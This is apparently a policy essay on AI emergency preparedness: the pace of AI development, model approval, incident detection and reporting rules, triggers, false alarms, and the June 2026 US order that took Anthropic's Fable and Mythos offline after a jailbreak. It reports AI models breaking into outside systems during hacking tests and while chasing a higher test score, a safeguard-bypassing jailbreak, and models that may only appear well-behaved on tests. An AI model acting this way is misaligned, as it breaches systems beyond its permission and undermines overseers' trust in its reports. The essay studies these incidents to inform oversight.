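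The daily death toll is an upper limit on the deaths caused by each day of delay, and the real number is probably far lower. One reader replied to the essay that designing a COVID-19 vaccine took almost no time, while testing, making and distributing it took much longer. Faster research would have saved little time. Another reader answered that AI could also help with trials and factories. Even so, a month's delay in AI would not necessarily delay every cure by a month.

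The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more formal case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping their yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. On these assumptions, launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

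That choice is artificial, because developers could also launch later. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research moves very fast, and nearly useless if it moves very slowly. He expects this research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In many versions of his model, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before wide use. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

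His timing models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. They assume everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 more years of life. But the 170,000 deaths a day he cites amount to about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that actual rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 points at his rate. The models also cut the death rate as soon as a launch succeeds, without allowing time to develop, test and distribute new treatments.

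In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who also cares whether future generations exist will accept much less risk of extinction, and a longer delay to reduce it. When he posted the paper online, Bostrom added that judging the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors that it leaves out.

### What slowing AI would gain

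By the second half of 2026, some of the people building frontier models were asking for a slower pace. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new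 essay*).

Whether a slowdown makes anyone safer depends on what people do with the time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on the size of the step. Gan shows that slowing down adds months of the first danger and does not by itself reduce the second. Delay without productive safety research can therefore increase the total risk.

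Gan then asks whether a government could promise to limit both monthly risk and delay, using an example based on judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of it. If the leader stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the leader can take at most 30 months.

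Safety research has to cut the final model's monthly risk by a factor of about 57 to keep it under the limit. If research is as productive as the example assumes, this takes at least 17 months with all of the company's computing power. Keeping both promises is impossible if research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

A company that waits can recover some of its progress because its computing power keeps growing. In the example, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the original development schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Such a policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, even when research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI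 services. These percentages depend on guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, but the example shows why a pause needs a research plan and a way to measure progress.

In an October 2026 article for Transformer, an AI news site, Bengio rejects trading some risk of catastrophe for faster progress, writing that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" (Bengio, 2026). He also rejects the argument that American companies must hurry to build advanced AI because Chinese ones will not wait, since he thinks nobody is ready to build it safely. Bengio has long experience of the field, but he also has a stake in a change of direction because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops what he considers a safer kind of AI.

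Society cannot follow a rule of zero risk, because waiting also carries some risk of catastrophe. A pandemic or a cyberattack could kill people whom better AI would have protected. Bengio's position is stronger as a rule about who decides whether to take a risk. A heart patient can consent to dangerous surgery, but nobody has asked the public to consent to the risk from AI. Volunteers in the COVID-19 challenge study had to agree before researchers exposed them to the virus, and the study put few other people in danger.

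### Defenses that have to start early

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and gave selected companies early access. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider this one of the easier AI threats to handle. Defenders such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a private version to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them, and may have needed only a few weeks. But organizations that depend on older software may take much longer to install the patches.

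Biological defenses take far longer. Even the international target for a new pandemic vaccine is 100 days. If a new model gives officials 30 days' warning of a danger and the defense takes 300 days to build, people go unprotected for 270 days, however quickly officials decide. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want governments to act before such a model exists. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment. The economic case for building vaccine factories early applies here almost unchanged. Spending too soon wastes a limited amount of money, and much of the equipment would also help against natural diseases.

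Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that some decisions, such as allowing the release of an open-weight model or the export of advanced chips, leave a government unable to act later. They also worry that officials who have prepared no moderate options may overreact to a frightening model with a ban. They think this happened with the June 2026 order.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the government should prepare without heavy regulation, by getting better at detecting new AI risks, changing policy quickly and containing incidents. It rejects a wait-and-see approach because many safeguards take time to develop. It also warns that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power, although high construction costs hurt nuclear power too.

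This approach resembles ordering the swine flu vaccine in 1976 without yet deciding to inject anyone. It costs little and is useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. It works less well for irreversible events. A skilled response team can limit the damage after someone publishes a dangerous model, but it cannot get the model back, so preparation does not remove the need to decide beforehand who may publish one.

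### Approving models like drugs

After Mythos appeared, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, called for FDA-style oversight, under which companies would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. But the administration's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Later in July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering an independent regulator with industry input, similar to FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body, and that its design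 would decide whether it worked.

Outside government, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has also called for an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to make developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy.

An approval requirement for AI models would give companies a strong reason to pay for good evidence, as it does with drugs. But a drug is a fixed product for a particular disease, and a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who do not. A general-purpose model has many uses, and the worst harm may come from a few users whom no trial would include. The FDA mostly weighs benefits and risks to the same patients, whereas a model may benefit its users while putting everyone else at risk.

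Developers now replace their best models within months, so even a one-year review would also leave defenders with outdated tools. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that a check before release misses the risks from models that companies use internally. The FDA's review of the CDC's COVID-19 test had a similar gap, because it did not cover manufacturing.

A harsh system could also make companies hide problems. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that executives who discover a dangerous biological ability in an AI model might hesitate to tell a government that has no clear procedure and may respond with a ban. A regulator would also need to see failed tests, as with the polio vaccine in 1955, so companies should be legally required to report failed tests.

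Amodei proposes a narrower system, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outside testers would examine models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers, and the government could block a model only for those: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Amodei heads a large AI company, so he has an interest in rules that it can afford more easily than smaller rivals can. Still, independent laboratories had the best record of finding bad COVID-19 tests, and a short list of dangers makes it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons.

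The case for requiring approval is strongest for publishing the weights of a very capable model, because publication is permanent. If a model stays on its developer's servers, staged release and a power to withdraw it can replace some of the testing beforehand, provided that someone is watching for harm. But testers of an open-weight model have to assume that attackers will remove its safeguards, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that few such models might then pass. An American license also would not bind foreign developers. Commey shows that if a hostile government already has an equally capable model, withholding the American one leaves that government just as capable and takes a tool away from defenders. Withholding it is then justified only if the harm it prevents from less sophisticated attackers, or the lasting damage it avoids, outweighs what the defenders lose.

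## Noticing an AI emergency and declaring it

Officials cannot restrict a dangerous model or warn its victims until they know something has gone wrong. Before a government declares an AI emergency, someone has to detect the problem, establish that an AI model caused it, report it to the authorities and judge how serious it is. AI companies hold most of the information needed for the early steps, and weeks or months can pass before any of it reaches an official.

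### From the first signal to the government

Detection can take longer than all the later steps together. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on July 30. The search missed a fourth, from January. Staff found it roughly seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

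Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The gap led the company to revise its past assessment of chemical and biological risks.

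The next step is attribution, or working out who or what caused the harm. A company under attack may see an intruder in its network but cannot easily tell whether it is a person or a model. The model's provider has transcripts that would show this, but may not know about the attack. OpenAI, for example, was slow to discover that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no provider has transcripts, and investigators may never identify the model. Engineers can fix the vulnerability without knowing which model was used, but officials need that information to decide which one to restrict.

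Someone then has to tell the government. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company whose worried employees do not know whom to contact or whether officials would take them seriously. They propose a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, regular government interviews with employees, and inspectors based inside the companies, as at nuclear plants. Inspectors would speed up detection as well as reporting, because they could look for problems before the company decided it had one.

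### Judging how serious it is

Experts may disagree about the danger even when they have the facts. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR assessed that rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was short and relied on Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves.

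That doubt makes a reassuring result much less informative. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1 percent if the tests detect the tendency 90 percent of the time, but only to about 5 percent if they detect it half the time.

Nobody yet knows how good these tests are. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on standard tests of good behavior, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that training may only have taught the models to do well on them.

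More access helps outsiders but does not remove the disagreement. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR had seen extensive private data this time, and it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automating AI research. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. An official who reads only the public version has to trust one side or the other.

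### Reporting deadlines

Several governments now require companies to report serious AI incidents, or are considering it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in California, New York and the European Union. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would set a national deadline for these reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in June, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as referred to committee.

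| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the developer's report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding law | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, other limits for other harms |
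| US AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, not law | 7 days, or sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm |

Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A second bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set a 72-hour deadline.

A shorter reporting deadline saves less time than the table suggests, because the deadline usually runs from when the developer discovers the incident. If discovery takes seven months, cutting the reporting time from 15 days to 3 shortens the total delay by only about 5 percent. Better monitoring could save far more time by helping developers discover incidents sooner.

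The definition of an incident also affects what gets reported. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds that California developers must report: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The statute, available in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody can fall outside all four categories.

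California's first AI safety law, SB 53, did not apply to the Hugging Face breach, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called its narrow scope a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the breach, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

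Moran's bill covers much more. A developer would have to report a model that tries to evade oversight, resist shutdown or access systems without permission, even if nobody is harmed. It would also have to report dangerous new abilities and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. But the bill exempts some behavior that appears only in tests designed to provoke it. Anthropic's four break-ins happened during hacking tests, so a company in the same position might argue that it had nothing to report.

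The bill would let companies send an incomplete first report and add to it later, which is sensible because the facts are rarely clear in the first week. The government generally could not use a report to sue or regulate the company that sent it, though it could still use the information to stop a threat. This would give companies less reason to hide problems, but officials would need separate evidence to punish a company for what it had reported.

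The bill would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of imminent or ongoing danger. It sets no deadline for deciding whether the danger is real or how to respond.

### Choosing a trigger

A trigger is an observation, agreed beforehand, that starts a specified emergency action. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. Governments and companies did not agree on the warning signs, and companies' safety frameworks differed on when to escalate a problem. The report also warns that containment may fail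 if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, so a trigger that requires proof of serious harm could come too late.

Companies have also used triggers. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. With this kind of trigger, a company takes a precaution unless it can rule out the danger, which avoids a long argument over whether the danger is certain.

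But a company can change its own triggers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues describe how Anthropic dropped a commitment in February 2026 to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, on the grounds that one company's restraint achieves little if others carry on. Thresholds have to change as researchers learn more, and Anthropic's reason for dropping the commitment has some force. Still, a government that wants to rely on a trigger should set the trigger itself, or at least require notice before a company changes it.

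Some useful triggers do not require measuring a model's abilities. Officials could agree to start a check if a model keeps acting after its operator has tried to stop it, if a developer cannot account for a copy of its weights, or if several hospitals report the same automated attack in one day. People can confirm events like these in hours.

### China's emergency plan

China has gone further than most countries in making AI part of its ordinary emergency system. Zhang and colleagues report that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as dangers for "mass monitoring and prevention."

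Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, rescuing people and limiting harm once an emergency begins, and rebuilding. In September 2025, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

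Levels of severity give officials options between ignoring a report and declaring a national emergency. They also let people practice on small incidents, which prepares the same staff and contacts for a large one. But the guide is not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures, and less with catastrophes. They recommend requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and to say beforehand what they will do at each threshold. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already works this way, with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight and "red lines" that can stop further development or release.

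Chinese regulators' handling of OpenClaw in early 2026 is an example of a limited response. The open-source AI agent had spread quickly through technology companies and local governments, and the national cybersecurity response team warned that it could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, where they had the most control and perhaps the most to lose.

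### False alarms

Reporting rules that cover near misses and suspicious behavior will bring in many reports that don't concern real emergencies. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports, of which 2 concern real emergencies. Its screening catches 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 998. On average it flags 1.8 real emergencies and 49.9 false alarms, so only about 3.5 percent of flagged reports concern real emergencies. COVID-19 antibody tests had the same problem in cities where few people had caught the disease.

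The agency can ignore the flagged reports, respond fully to each one, or take a cheap, reversible first step while it checks the facts. To compare these options, suppose an emergency does $10 billion of harm if nobody deals with it. A full response, such as shutting down a widely used model, costs $1 billion and stops the harm. The first step costs $20 million, and a real emergency does $1 billion of harm while the agency checks. If the check confirms the danger, the agency then carries out the full response.

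| Policy for the 51.7 flagged reports | Cost of responses | Harm from real emergencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | $0 | $18.0 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Respond fully to each | $51.7 billion | $0 | $51.7 billion |
| Take a cheap first step, then check | $2.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.6 billion |

Acting fully on every report costs more than ignoring them all, because the agency pays for about 28 false alarms for each real emergency it stops. The cheap first step costs about a quarter as much as ignoring the reports, and it would remain the better choice until it cost about $280 million.

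These figures assume that the check is always right. If it is only as accurate as the first screening, it misses some real emergencies and leads to some needless shutdowns, and the total rises to about $8.6 billion. Even so, about 39 percent of the reports that pass both are real, compared with 3.5 percent after the screening alone. This improvement depends on the check being independent of the screening. If the same company supplies the evidence for both, or the same model reads the transcripts twice, the check is likely to repeat the screening's mistakes.

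The comparison also assumes that the first step prevents most of the harm while the report is being checked. If a real emergency did more than about $27 billion of harm in that time, responding fully to every flagged report would be cheaper. That could happen if someone were about to publish the weights of a very dangerous model. For most reports, a developer could cut off the accounts involved, preserve its records and warn likely victims the same day, then restore access if the alarm proved false.

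Fast confirmation is therefore worth investing in. Officials can agree beforehand which outside laboratory will do the check, which records the developer must hand over and who will answer the phone on weekends. Regular drills, which Wasil and colleagues recommend, would show whether these arrangements work.

### Why warnings fail, and the cost of crying wolf

In past health emergencies, warnings often stopped before they reached someone who could act. Bernice Eddy's supervisor never told the licensing committee that samples of Cutter's polio vaccine had paralyzed monkeys. In February 2020, the FDA learned from news reports how few laboratories were using the CDC's faulty COVID-19 test. A direct channel helps prevent this. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal where developers and members of the public can report AI incidents confidentially.

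Even a warning that reaches the right official may have no effect. In the example, an official who dismissed every flagged report would be right more than 96 percent of the time. They would look sensible for months, and their superiors might praise them for avoiding needless disruption. An agency that wants its staff to take warnings seriously has to judge them on whether they check each report promptly, because scoring them on how often they are right rewards them for dismissing every report.

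Officials may also distrust whoever gives the warning. A company that describes its own model as dangerous is also advertising how powerful the model is, and may want rules that burden its rivals. This suspicion is reasonable, but it is a reason to get the warning checked independently and quickly.

An emergency can also be hard to recognize when risk rises slowly. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect," in which risk rises in small steps and no single step seems to justify an alarm. Comparing each new model only with the last one makes the total increase harder to notice. A fixed trigger, set before the changes begin, lets officials see how far risk has risen.

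False alarms make people less willing to respond to the next warning. The agency in the example would see an average of about 28 false alarms for each real emergency, or more than six months of false alarms if it handled one flagged report a week. If its staff grew tired and began ignoring half of the flagged reports, the expected cost would rise from $4.6 billion to $11.3 billion, an increase much larger than the savings from doing fewer checks.

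The public hears about declared emergencies but seldom about routine checks. The vaccine pauses of 2021 gave little evidence that one short, well-explained pause does lasting damage to public trust, but nobody has tested the effect of several mistaken AI emergencies in a row. Agencies can reduce the risk to trust by reserving the word "emergency" for confirmed cases and giving the first step a plainer name, such as a safety check. After a false alarm, they should publish what prompted the check and what it found, as far as security allows, so that people can see why it was worth making.

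## Restricting an AI model: the United States order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline because of a reported weakness in the safeguards of one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call it the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials acted about a day after they heard of the problem, and critics say they imposed a damaging restriction before establishing that the danger was real.

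### A voluntary scheme for early access

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21. According to Lawfare, the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Under the draft order, companies could have chosen to give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump feared the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

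On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, a version with a period of up to 30 days. Companies and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to get new models early, and agencies had until August to set up the process. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction. But he told the Associated Press, in a story Fortune carried, that it gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" it against companies it was clashing with. One of these was Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

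### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defenders.

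Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By Herrera and Nolan's account, Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

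The two sides disagree about what happened next. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* says senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model. The Miami Herald quotes him as saying, "Dario refused." But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

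At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including U.S. residents and its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the order would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

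### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by June 14, but talks had stalled by June 16. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, judged Anthropic's changes inadequate, and the company made more.

On June 26, Lutnick let more than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time." He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

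On June 26 OpenAI announced that officials had asked it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration would approve customers case by case. The administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. The wider release was still on hold on July 3.

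OpenAI described these limits as voluntary, but it may not have felt free to refuse after seeing a rival lose its best models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026).

### The government's reasons and what it obtained

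Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat, because none had reached Mythos's level. Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. A person familiar with the government's thinking said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

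Trust between the government and Anthropic was already low. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company named in other reports said the suspicion was baseless, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, some officials already wanted the controls when the jailbreak gave them an occasion to act.

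The government got a stronger safeguard out of the talks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that when Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The company also offered officials earlier access to new models, along with computing power to test them. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

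### Objections from Anthropic and outside experts

Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order and found that other public models could do the same things. Its later tests supported this. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet stop every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt almost all new releases.

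Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. According to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order, which they warned could help America's adversaries.

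Lawyers doubted that Lutnick had the power to issue the order. The export rule he cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable probably does not count as receiving an export, because the user gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three published opinions in which the same bureau had treated remote access to software as outside its rules. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

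An order can be prudent even if its legal basis is weak, but in a worse emergency officials cannot rely on a power that a court may strike down. They may have had little choice in June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may only be able to issue private orders to single companies. Amodei and others have proposed a clearer legal power to block or withdraw models.

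Some critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Dean Ball, who briefly worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*). Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But OpenAI agreed to its limits before launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

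### Five questions about a restriction

On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Together with the critics' arguments, the letter suggests five questions to ask about any emergency restriction on a model:

- What harm did officials fear, and how soon could it happen?
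- What evidence did they share?
- Was the measure broader than the concern?
- What did it cost users and defenders?
- Could officials reverse it, and what would end it?

Attackers with Mythos's full abilities might do great damage in days, and Bessent was especially worried about the financial system. But the order could prevent that harm only if the jailbreak let attackers do something they could not already do. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations. That is surprising, because Anthropic was keeping customer data for 30 days and the model was only three days old, so the company could have searched its records for the technique.

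Officials shared very little evidence. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He did not describe the evaluation's findings, and he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. When regulators paused COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, they published the number of known clotting cases and the number of people vaccinated, so outsiders could check their reasoning. Details of a jailbreak can help attackers, which justifies some secrecy toward the public but not withholding the details from the company that has to fix the problem.

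The order was also much broader than the reported problem. A weakness in Fable's safeguards did not justify taking Mythos from vetted defenders, who already had the abilities those safeguards were meant to block. The quarrel over Anthropic's list of foreign partners might have justified removing some of those partners, but it had nothing to do with American companies. Fear of Chinese and Russian intelligence does not explain why Canadians and Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access.

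The cost is hard to quantify. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but those users still had Anthropic's older models. American defenders lost Mythos for two weeks. Foreign partners waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating their access on June 30. Some flaws they would have found probably stayed unfixed in the meantime. A British MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable, and European politicians cited the "kill switch" as a reason to build their own AI. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI companies might now be less open with the government, which could be the most lasting cost.

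The best argument for the order is that it was reversible, since Anthropic could restore access to both models within a day of getting permission. But six days into the shutdown, the members of Congress were still asking what criteria would end it and who would decide. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Officials eventually accepted a fix for one bypass technique, along with Anthropic's promises.

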